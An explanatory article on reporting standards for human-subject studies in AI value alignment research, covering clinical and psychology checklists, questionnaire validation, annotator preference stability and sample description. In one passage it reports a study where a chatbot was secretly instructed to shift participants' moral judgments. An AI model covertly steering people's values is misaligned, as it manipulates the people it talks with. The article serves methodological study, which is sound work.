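# Reporting standards for human-subject experiments in value alignment research

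## What these experiments are and what a reporting standard is for

Value alignment is the fit between an AI system's behaviour and what people consider important, so researchers often have to consult people to find out whether a system is aligned. Participants fill in questionnaires about their values, pick the better of two chatbot replies, or judge whether an assistant acted as they would have wished. A study like this is a human-subject experiment if it collects new data from people under conditions the researchers set. Annotators, whom AI developers pay to label, rate or compare model outputs, also count as subjects when a paper's conclusions depend on their judgments.

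A reporting standard is an agreed list of what a paper must disclose about a study, not a set of rules for running it. Clinical researchers have had one for randomised trials since 1996, and psychologists have had their own since 2008. Evaluators of AI systems are only now drafting equivalents, and the experiments these would have to cover are varied.

### Four kinds of experiment

Some experiments elicit values or preferences. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and had them fill in a 57-item questionnaire. The researchers turned the answers into profiles over 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values (such as security, benevolence and self-direction) underlies much of this literature. They used the profiles to select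 scenarios, then asked participants to rate which values a model's replies expressed, ignoring whether they shared those values. In preference experiments, researchers can skip the questionnaire and ask people to choose between two replies. Developers use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Evaluators use them to compare finished models. Prolific's conference talk *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026) presents one such comparison, HUMAINE, which takes the judges' demographic groups into account.

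Other researchers ask users for their impression of a system. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, built a 13-item questionnaire from the ratings of 607 users and checked its structure on 259 more. It gives one score for value understanding, which is whether the system appears to grasp what matters to its user, and another for value manifestation, which is whether its actions reflect it. Both scores measure the user's perception, formed by watching the system behave. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants looked at two charts of their own values, one drawn from a standard survey and one that a language model had inferred from their chats, without knowing which was which. Three quarters thought the survey chart represented them better.

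Researchers can also give people and models the same test and compare the results. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested language models and 55 US-born participants recruited from Prolific, first measuring the values they declared on a 40-item questionnaire and then the values they enacted when choosing what to do in realistic scenarios. The models resembled one another closely, but the people differed much more, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 (close to opposite priorities) to 0.98.

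The fourth kind of experiment tests whether a system changes a person's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift the rating, and four with a neutral one. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. Where it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot moved much less, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. If shifts of this size are real, they also matter to the other kinds of experiment,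 because a participant who talks with a system before judging it may no longer hold quite the same values as before.

### How two labs can both report "better aligned"

Two labs can both report that their new models are better aligned than the old ones when they have measured different things. One lab might count how often people choose the new model's replies over the old model's, which measures preferences between particular pieces of text. Another might average users' scores for perceived alignment, which reflect their impressions of how the model treats them.

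Hegemann and colleagues help explain why these can differ. They distinguish values, which are lasting priorities that hold across situations, from goals, which serve those values in a particular task, and from preferences, which are rankings of the options at hand. In their example, an assistant answers a lecturer's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and the assistant refuses because the lecturer has always refused such requests. The lecturer would have granted this one, so the assistant missed the value behind the lecturer's past choices even though it had a good record of them.

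Papers often don't say which level they mean. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on AI value alignment. Of those papers, 79% did not define or describe values, and 82% used preferences as a substitute for them. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some researchers meant the coordination of objective functions (the quantities a system is built to maximise), while others meant a preference among social norms. McKinlay and colleagues propose treating alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, which also differs from a score at one moment.

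How well a model matches human values can also depend on which people it is compared with. A model could be compared with the 55 Americans in *Knowing But Not Doing*. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) instead used respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. It sorted them into five types of value profile and found that the mix of types differs between countries. The same model could therefore be close to the average of one sample and some way from that of another. The method of measurement matters too, even when the people are the same. In *AI and My Values*, the profiles inferred from chat correlated only moderately, at about 0.58, with the same participants' survey answers.

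Researchers can combine or compare the two labs' results only if both papers print the question they asked and describe the people who answered it. None of this makes either lab wrong.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

"Readers should not have to infer what was probably done", wrote the medical statistician Douglas Altman. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current reporting standard for clinical trials, opens with this line, and the standard aims only to spare readers that guesswork. Its checklist contains no recommendations on designing, running or analysing a trial. A badly designed study can satisfy every item, and Hopewell and colleagues say that nobody should use the checklist to measure a trial's quality.

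The moral-judgment experiment shows what readers still gain from detailed reporting. Teng and colleagues report that the persuasive chatbot moved ratings more than the neutral one, with an effect size (Cohen's d, a difference expressed in standard deviations) of 0.181. They also report the test statistic, 3.514 on 51 people, and the two means and their standard deviations. Dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of people, one common way to get d for paired data, gives about 0.49. Using the means and standard deviations gives about 0.85. Neither matches 0.181, so there is a calculation or typing error. Readers can detect it because the paper reports the statistics needed to check the effect size, and they can use the raw shifts in ratings instead. But disclosure alone doesn't correct the number or show which step failed.

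The same paper has a second problem, in its design. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, an effect known as regression to the mean. The neutral condition does little to rule out this effect, because its ratings averaged 5.58 at the start and had little room to move towards the middle. Teng and colleagues state that supplementary analyses exclude this explanation. Readers know to look for those analyses because the paper gives the chatbot's rule in full, and few would have done so if it had said only that the chatbot "argued for a change".

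### The standards other fields have written

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) grew out of two 1994 initiatives, SORT and Asilomar, by people who thought published reports of medical trials were too incomplete to judge. It first appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the 2025 revision, Hopewell and colleagues searched the literature for criticisms, surveyed 317 participants about possible changes over three rounds, and settled the wording after a meeting of 30 experts.

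The 2025 checklist has 30 items, ordered like a paper from title to limitations, and comes with a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. A new section on open science covers the trial's registration, its protocol and analysis plan, access to data and code, and funding. Several items apply to AI experiments almost unchanged. Under these items, authors describe the intervention in enough detail for others to replicate it, and separately report how they delivered it. They specify each outcome in advance and report how and when they measured it. They also list important changes made after the trial began and explain why they made them. However, the checklist is mainly for trials that randomly assign each participant to one of two groups, and separate extensions cover other designs.

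Psychologists needed a broader standard because much of their research doesn't involve trials. The American Psychological Association (APA) published its first *Journal Article Reporting Standards*, or JARS, in 2008. After ten years of use, *Journal article reporting standards for quantitative research in psychology* (Appelbaum, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) recommended revisions. In the current version, APA's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020), one table applies to every study that collects new data, and authors add further tables for designs such as randomised experiments, observational or longitudinal studies, and replications. For alignment research, its most useful addition to CONSORT is probably the part on measurement. Authors report how reliable their scores were in their own sample, how closely raters agreed, and what evidence supports any questionnaire they created for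 the study. Researchers studying perceived alignment need to report this because they can't take their measuring instrument for granted, as researchers testing a blood-pressure drug more or less can.

Political scientists borrowed from CONSORT and JARS for their own standard, which Gerber, Arceneaux and colleagues (2014) set out in *Reporting Guidelines for Experimental Research* on behalf of a committee of the American Political Science Association. The committee first drew up separate lists for laboratory, field and survey experiments. It then compared them with CONSORT, JARS and the rules of economics journals, and found enough overlap to write a single standard. The standard covers hypotheses, subjects, allocation, treatments and results, and authors who follow it supply the exact wording of instructions and survey questions.

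The draft called for a table of each group's characteristics before treatment, as evidence of random assignment. During the comment period, the political scientist Diana Mutz objected that such a table doesn't show that assignment was random, because chance alone produces differences between groups, and that it tempts researchers into poor statistical adjustments. The committee kept the table but changed the stated reason to detecting errors. Its general rule was to include a table that might turn out useless rather than omit information that some readers could use. That rule is sensible for a young field, although it makes checklists longer.

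Researchers in human-robot interaction, a neighbour of human-computer interaction (HCI), are still writing their reporting standard. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2023) traces the work to a study group formed in 2020 under IEEE, the engineering association that publishes many technical standards. IEEE approved the project, P3108, in late 2021. The draft form, meant as an appendix to a paper, has some fields that alignment researchers could adopt directly. In these, researchers report the demographics of their sample alongside those of the population they want to study, and explain how they altered any existing scale. Nine experts who reviewed a web version, described in *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*, saw substantial value in it and wanted more on qualitative work.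 Beyond reporting, P3108 also advises on how to design and run a study. In May 2026 its chair was still looking for reviewers for a draft of 65 to 70 pages, with submission to IEEE planned for the same year (Bagchi, 2026, *Call for Reviewers*).

### Carrying trial standards over to AI safety

The argument for borrowing medicine's reporting standards is that AI safety has begun to rely on the same type of evidence, for decisions of similar weight, without the reporting habits that let readers interpret it. The clearest example so far is human uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. One complained that developers' published summaries often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or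 whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. Clinical researchers faced this problem decades ago and have a tested list of remedies.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is the most developed attempt to adapt existing reporting standards to AI evaluation. Its 33 guidelines are grouped under five principles, which are four standard forms of validity plus transparency. It also offers a template for claims: in this population and task, access to this system caused a change of this size in this outcome, compared with this alternative, over this period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what its study supports, and the same test would work just as well for claims about alignment.

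The first limit of this borrowing is that models change quickly, whereas a drug stays the same during a trial. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. A lab can't easily rerun its study on the next model either, because it would have to recruit new people. CONSORT-AI, an extension for clinical AI, covers software versions but is written for a fixed system in a medical setting. This seems to me a reason to report the system in more detail, even though a detailed report can't restore access to a withdrawn model.

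The second limit is that the field has not agreed on which outcomes to measure. CONSORT requires authors to name the outcome they measured, and its checklist gives the example of systolic blood pressure, which any clinic can measure in the same way. Alignment research has no equivalent outcome, and the guidelines for AI trials do not provide one because they concentrate on human performance. Two labs can therefore follow the same reporting standard and still measure different things, although the standard can require them to say so.

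Much of the work is also exploratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should aim for rich description of how people use the system. This is a fair objection to some of the 33 guidelines, such as the one that sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims. It is a much weaker objection to disclosure requirements. CONSORT already lists "exploratory" among the frameworks that authors can declare, and a descriptive study depends on a full account of what happened even more than a hypothesis test does.

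Researchers may not use a reporting standard that fits their work badly. *Developing a reporting guideline for social and psychological intervention trials* reported in 2013 that behavioural scientists knew of CONSORT but few used it. They often thought it wrong for their trials, partly because biostatisticians and medical researchers had written it with little outside help. An extension for social and psychological interventions followed in 2018. The AI guidelines have not yet been through a similar process, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that no one has tested whether following them improves research. It also warns against adopting only some of them, because strength on one guideline does not make up for a gap in another. That warning applies to a study's soundness, but a partial list is still useful for reporting, because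 a paper that gives the model version and omits the recruitment method is easier to interpret than one that omits both.

### An invented study

In an invented study, a lab compares model A with model B, which it has tuned on stated values, meaning what people said was important to them. The lab recruits 240 adults and shows them all the same 10 prompts. For each prompt, each participant chooses between a reply from A and a reply from B. Participants choose B's reply in 1,320 of the 2,400 comparisons, so B's choice share is 55%. Choice share is the proportion of paired comparisons in which people choose a model's reply, and many papers call it the win rate.

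The lab might announce that tuning on stated values produced a better aligned model. A reader cannot tell from the figures alone where the 240 adults came from, whether the stated values were theirs or someone else's, or whether the lab asked which reply was better or which one fitted their values. The same 55% would result if every participant slightly favoured B, if participants split evenly on nine prompts and all chose B on the tenth, or if 24 people chose B every time and the other 216 had no preference.

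## Stating what was measured

The 55% in the invented study is a count of choices between pieces of text. Whether it also measures value alignment depends on what the lab meant by alignment, what it asked people, and whether they had a view on the matter. Psychologists call what a study is meant to measure its construct. Researchers can't observe a construct such as perceived value alignment directly, so they need evidence that a score reflects it. Construct validity is the degree to which they have that evidence.

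### Values, goals and preferences

Hegemann and colleagues take their distinction between values, goals and preferences from McKinlay and colleagues, who found alignment researchers using the three words interchangeably. People's values lead to their goals, and their goals to their preferences, but working backwards is much harder. Someone who knows a person's goal can't necessarily tell which value led to it, and a choice between two replies shows a preference, which is a step further from the value.

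Suppose one of the invented study's prompts asks how to care for an ageing parent, and a participant picks B's reply. She might care about family duty, want practical advice, or just like shorter answers, but the lab records the same choice in each case. If it reports that choice as a value, readers can't tell why she made it or predict what she would choose when duty to her parent conflicts with her own health. One choice between two texts also doesn't show which of her values matters more to her.

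Reporting a preference between specific replies as a measure of how much people value personalisation can be badly misleading. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. When Claude Opus 5 wrote both replies under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised one in 48.1% of comparisons and the other in 36.5%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, participants preferred the personalised one in 30.7% and the other in 59.5%. The study picked the model at random for each question, so the gap probably reflects differences in the replies rather than in people's values. A lab that had used only one of the models would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

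The 82% that Hegemann and colleagues cite for this substitution comes from Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, as does the 79% for papers that leave values undefined. They also found that 90% of the papers treated values as measurable and that 91% named no particular group whose values a system should follow. Their sample leans towards work on RLHF and related training. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four founding works in that area, sorted them by citation count, and kept 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Papers that build on RLHF will mostly use preferences, because RLHF takes preferences as input.

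The 79% figure is also imprecise. Two of the co-authors rated each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defines value. Two raters who each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.22. The raters agreed more on the preferences question (86%, with a kappa of 0.47). It is still believable that most of these papers don't define values, particularly as McKinlay and colleagues made a similar complaint based on a different search, but the exact share could easily be noticeably higher or lower than 79%.

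Some papers state the limits of what they measured, which can take only a sentence. Smart and colleagues quote one of the four founding works, in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

### Building a questionnaire: the Perceived Value Alignment Scale

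A lab that wants to measure more than preferences can ask users directly whether a system seems to share their values. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale, a 13-item questionnaire by Hegemann and colleagues, is the most careful attempt so far, and readers can follow each step in the October 2026 paper.

The researchers first defined perceived value alignment as how far a person perceives an artificial agent's values, goals and preferences as congruent with their own, after interacting with it and observing its behaviour. They then collected 1,429 items from questionnaires on related ideas, such as teamwork and shared understanding. They reworded these to fit any system, partly with a language model, and cut duplicates, irrelevant items and items tied to one kind of use, leaving 274.

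Seven experts read the definition and rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4. The 106 items with a mean rating above 2.5 were kept. That threshold is fairly low, and the experts came from the authors' professional network.

Next, people recruited through Prolific each watched or read one of six scenarios, including ones with an autonomous car, a household robot and a chatbot voicing harmful ideas, and rated all 106 items. The sample size is 607 in the abstract but 601 in the account of recruitment. Hegemann and colleagues then removed 88 careless responses (14.5% by their count) and kept 518 for the analysis. The 88 and 518 add up to 606, and 88 is 14.5% of 606 or 607 but 14.6% of 601, so 601 looks like the error.

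The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis on these responses. This method identifies groups of items that people tend to answer alike and treats each group as a sign of one underlying factor. Two standard rules for choosing the number of factors suggested eight and six. The researchers judged from a plot that two was right, because further factors explained little and would have been hard to interpret. They kept 15 items, each tied mainly to one factor, and named the factors value understanding and value manifestation.

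They then tested this structure on new people with a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure fixed in advance fits the data. The counts don't match here either. Of the 296 people who finished, they removed 41, which leaves 255, but they report a sample of 259. They dropped two items that did badly, and the remaining 13 fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.969, where 1 is the best possible. But they used the second sample both to choose the final items and to test them, so nobody has yet confirmed the 13-item version on fresh data.

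Both scales were highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.905 for manifestation and 0.890 for understanding (alpha rises towards 1 as the items in a scale become more strongly correlated). To test validity, the study checked whether scores were related to other measures as the definition implies. Among 225 people, both scores rose with trust in the system (correlations of 0.64 and 0.60), fell as people found it creepier (−0.54 and −0.45), and were only weakly related to a general liking for technology (0.17 and 0.11). With a sample of 658, the study compared a careful self-driving car with a risky one, and a travel agent that planned a trip to London with one that chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Manifestation scores differed by 0.81 standard deviations for the cars and 0.96 for the travel agents, and understanding scores differed by 0.24 and 0.45.

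The travel agent raises a doubt about what the scale measures, because users can mark a system down for booking the wrong London without thinking that its priorities differ from theirs. None of the 13 items contains the word "value". Manifestation was more closely related to reliability and competence, at 0.67, than to any other trust subscale. Hegemann and colleagues predicted that link and argue that users can infer shared values only from outcomes. Even so, a lab that reports a higher manifestation score should check whether its system has simply become better at the task.

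Item wording may also partly explain the two factors. All five remaining manifestation items are negative ("I reject this system's preferred action"), and all eight understanding items are positive. People often answer negative items alike whatever their content, so a factor analysis can group items by wording instead of by the perception they are meant to measure. The only positively worded manifestation item, on whether the user could influence the system's decisions, was one of the two that failed in the second sample. A version with both positive and negative items for each factor would show how much of the two-factor structure depends on wording.

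Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Participants watched or read about systems rather than using them, all were English speakers in the United States or Britain, and the researchers tested a six-item short form only on the data they used to create it. They left out a retest because perceived alignment depends on the interaction and isn't a lasting trait. Scores should therefore change after a new interaction, but they could have run a retest by showing people the same video twice.

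### Whether there was a preference to record

Annotators' choices between replies look simpler than questionnaires, and developers rarely ask for evidence that these choices are valid measures. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should ask for it. The paper draws on sixty years of survey research to describe what an annotator's response might be other than a genuine preference.

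An annotator's answer might be a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what amounted to random answers. The answer might also be a constructed preference, formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording produces a different answer. Or annotators might understand the question differently. To one person "helpful" means informative, to another emotionally supportive, and to a third something they can act on. Averaging their answers then mixes three constructs under one label.

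*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) also provides evidence for constructed preferences in this setting. Fifty people recruited on Prolific chose between pairs of AI replies and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and many praised the reply they had rejected. The page showed only one reply, so this was partly a test of memory, and it doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary. But it is good evidence that an annotator's written reason may not be the reason for the choice.

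Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in individual people's scores in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. In PluriHarms (2026), American annotators scored how harmful prompts were, without seeing replies. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent, although some of those prompts differed in ways that should change the score. For PRISM, they give two incompatible figures at the same similarity threshold: 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in the main text and 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in an appendix. Their figure for the median annotator, 56%, fits the second much better. Until they explain the difference, no rate for PRISM is reliable enough to quote.

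They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misreadings of the task and one as a real but unsettled view. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. These counts are weak evidence. The researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency, so 25 out of 44 isn't the share of non-attitudes among annotations generally. They also based the labels on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which made it almost certain that greetings would count as non-attitudes. A greeting might also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

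The PluriHarms comparison is stronger because it includes three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about executives' education and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree about the reactor pair.

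In their most quoted result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, and that the more consistent half scored prompts 13 points higher on average. (An appendix puts the changed verdicts at 17 prompts, which matches only if the analysis covered about 91.) They conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient. However, their measure of consistency compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and it doesn't use repeated items. An annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will therefore look less consistent than one who scores them all at 95. Removing annotators who make these distinctions would raise the average without making it more valid.

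### What unstable choices can still show

Developers can reasonably respond that a preference doesn't have to be stable to be informative. If someone picks reply A three times out of four, she has a weak preference for A, and a statistical model can learn it from many such choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences.

Experiments on reward models, which developers train to predict people's choices, partly support the reply. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the training labels with random ones. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 80% with a quarter of the labels random and 72% with three quarters random. It fell to chance only when all the labels were random. Group results can also be stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and estimated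 preferences in each. The halves agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. If the invented lab repeated its study on similar people, B's share would probably be near 55% again, even if many individuals changed their minds.

The reply depends on errors cancelling out, and some don't. Two rewordings in PluriHarms show the difference. For a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. Adding annotators would average out the inconsistency in the software scores but would not remove the 15-point gap between the reactor averages.

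Errors are also more common in contested cases, where they do the most damage. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over ten sessions in two weeks, switching the patients' positions. In the larger of their two studies, which recruited 82 participants, people departed from their own usual answer about 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed on the case, and 12% to 14% of the time when opinion was divided. Wu tested whether it matters which labels are wrong by reversing 30% of the labels in a training set. Reversing the clearest comparisons left the reward model's signal largely intact, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. Developers most need to know people's values in contested cases, so repeating questions is more important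 for these than for easy cases.

Repetition can't detect the third problem, different readings of a word. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer very consistently. Researchers have to test instead for measurement invariance, which means that a question or scale works the same way in different groups. With a questionnaire, they can compare people from two groups who have the same overall score. If one group still agrees more with an item, that item means something different to them, and a difference between the groups' totals may come from the item rather than their views. A single choice question doesn't allow this test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the question, or replacing "helpful" with narrower questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity.

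### Repeating two prompts in the invented study

Test-retest reliability is how consistently people answer when asked the same thing again. In the invented study, the lab shows each of the 240 participants two of the ten prompts a second time, with the positions of the replies randomised again. Of the 480 repeated choices, 336 (70%) match the participant's first choice.

The simplest interpretation is that every choice is either stable, and always repeats, or random, and repeats half the time. If s is the stable share, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.70, so s is 40%. Of the original 2,400 choices, 960 are then stable and 1,440 random. The random ones should split evenly, giving B 720. B won 1,320 in total, so its other 600 wins came from stable choices, which is 62.5% of the 960. On this interpretation, B's advantage is larger than its overall 55% share would imply, but only among a minority of the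 choices.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The two repeated prompts are typical of all ten.
- Nobody repeats a choice from memory. If participants remembered and repeated a fifth of their random choices, the stable share would fall to 25% and B's share of it would rise to 70%.
- Random choices favour neither model. If B's replies are longer and undecided people drift towards length, part of B's advantage has nothing to do with values.
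- Nobody changes their mind for a good reason between the two showings.
- No choice lies between stable and random.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose instead that every participant leans towards one reply on every prompt and picks it 82% of the time. The lab would again see 70% of choices repeat, but none of them would be random, and B would be the favoured reply in 58% of cases. Showing each prompt twice can't distinguish these accounts, though a third or fourth showing would help. Moving the replies between showings does rule out one error, because someone who always clicks on the left would look perfectly stable if the replies stayed where they were.

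A 70% repeat rate is realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called a reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few people the gap could be chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger preferences. The equation above doesn't apply to this study because participants could also answer "about the same", so a random answer would match less than half the time.

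Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that these retests cost $250 on a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats to judge an individual annotator. The invented lab has only two repeats per person and few items to separate them from the originals, so it can report the reliability of the whole set of choices but not of any one participant.

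### What to report

The table lists what a paper needs to include for readers to know what the researchers measured. It applies to both paired choices and questionnaires.

| Item | Choices between replies | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Whether a choice stands for a preference, a goal or a value | The construct and each subscale, in a sentence |
| Exact wording | The question, instructions and answer options, including any tie | Every item, the scoring and any changes to the original |
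| Source | The earlier study that used the question, or a note that it is new | Where the items came from and which version the study used |
| Reliability | The share of choices that repeat, the delay, and whether positions changed | Internal consistency in this sample, and a retest with the same material |
| Validity evidence | How choices relate to another measure, such as participants' own value profiles | Factor structure, links to related scales, and differences between systems that should score differently |
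| Invariance | How people in each group understood the key words | Whether each item works the same way in the groups compared |

Reliability figures should be reported with their formula, because measures that sound similar aren't comparable. Boerstler and colleagues count how often people gave their own more frequent answer, which can never be below 50%. Someone who gives that answer 86% of the time would give the same answer on two random occasions only about 76% of the time. A full account can take only a few lines, as in the appendix to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Annotators repeated 24 ratings of how similar two replies were, after the researchers reversed the order of the replies. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 cases, and no rating moved by more than one point out of five.

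Many labs will have no evidence for some rows, especially invariance. They should say so and limit their claims to what their evidence supports. The invented lab has no evidence yet that choosing B's reply reflects what people consider important. It can report that participants chose B's replies in 55% of comparisons and repeated 70% of their choices, without calling B "better aligned".

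## Reporting who took part and on what terms

The 240 adults in the invented study chose B's replies in 55% of comparisons. Whether other people would do the same depends on who the participants were, how the lab found them and whom it left out.

### Matching participants to the claim

A paper on "human values" reports the values of its participants and, at best, of a population they represent. It should name that population. A random sample of a country's adults supports claims about that country's adults, but most alignment researchers recruit from an online platform, sometimes with quotas that match the sample to the census on traits such as age and sex. Quotas make the sample resemble the public only on those traits. For example, a 70-year-old who does paid studies online probably has more experience with computers than most people her age.

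Researchers who want to find out whether a product suits its users should recruit those users, such as lecturers for an assistant that answers lecturers' mail. Domain experts can say whether medical advice is correct, but they have no special authority over how a patient should weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are quick and cheap to recruit. Their judgments support claims about crowdworkers' preferences, or about a model trained on those judgments. Authors can rate replies themselves to try out a task, but they know the hypothesis and may recognise which model wrote a reply, so their ratings are poor evidence of anyone else's values.

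González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that evaluators' backgrounds and social positions shape the models trained on their feedback. They add that individual evaluators don't have to be balanced, because people with clear but different views can produce a balanced result together. If so, a paper needs to report the spread of views in the group as well as the average. The argument comes mainly from the philosophy of science and doesn't show how large the effect is, but estimating its size for a particular model requires a description of the evaluators.

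OpenAI set a useful precedent with InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They picked people who did well on a screening test, which partly measured how closely an applicant's rankings of replies matched the researchers' own. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also favoured people who already agreed with the researchers. Readers can allow for this bias because the paper describes the test rather than mentioning only "human feedback".

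### Describing the sample

| Item | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | The platform, firm or mailing list, and which of its members could see the study |
| Country and language | Where participants lived, the language of the materials, and who translated them |
| Dates | The first and last day of data collection |
| Eligibility and screening | Every requirement, including minimum approval ratings, and how many people each ruled out |
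| Quotas | The traits, the targets, and whether the sample met them |
| Exclusions | Each rule, when the researchers set it, and how many people it removed from each group |
| Dropout | How many people left, from which group, and at what point |
| Weighting | The traits, the source of the population figures, and the results with and without weights |

The dates of data collection show which technology participants could have used. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found no AI agents operating a browser in their survey. They collected the data in July and August 2025, before such agents were widely available, so the result is weak evidence about 2026.

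Weighting gives some participants' answers more influence so that the sample's mix matches the population's. Suppose that 168 of the invented study's 240 participants are under 35 and choose B 60% of the time, while the 72 older participants choose it 43% of the time, which produces the lab's overall 55%. In a population where only 30% of adults are under 35, the weighted share for B is 48%, so A becomes the majority choice. The weighted figure describes that population better, but 70% of it now depends on 72 people, and weighting can't represent anyone who never joins the platform.

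### When platform and country coincide

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of AI systems with different ethical features. They used 11 choices per person to estimate how much weight people gave to each of 11 principles. Privacy had a weight of 0.23 in the whole sample but 0.08 in China. Carroll and colleagues conclude that culture shapes which principles people value most.

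Participants in three of the countries came through Prolific, while those in China came through another platform, Credamo. If Credamo's members differ from Prolific's in education, pay or how carefully they answer, the difference looks like one between China and the West. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effects of country and platform, because no country used both platforms. Age is a more manageable problem. The Chinese participants were 32.5 years old on average and the Americans 42.0, but each country had people in every age group, so researchers could adjust for age. The comparison between countries doesn't include that adjustment.

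Careless answers are a particular concern because they pull every estimated weight towards zero, and the Chinese weights were below the overall ones for nine of the 11 principles. Carroll and colleagues' test showed that countries differed in preferences, consistency or both, but it couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. Carelessness alone wouldn't change the order of the principles. In China, fairness came first and privacy fifth, but the gap between them is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

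Carroll and colleagues put 47% of participants in an "ethically disengaged" group, which had almost no preferences and was most common in China. They suggest that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI, but people who clicked at random would have ended up in the same group.

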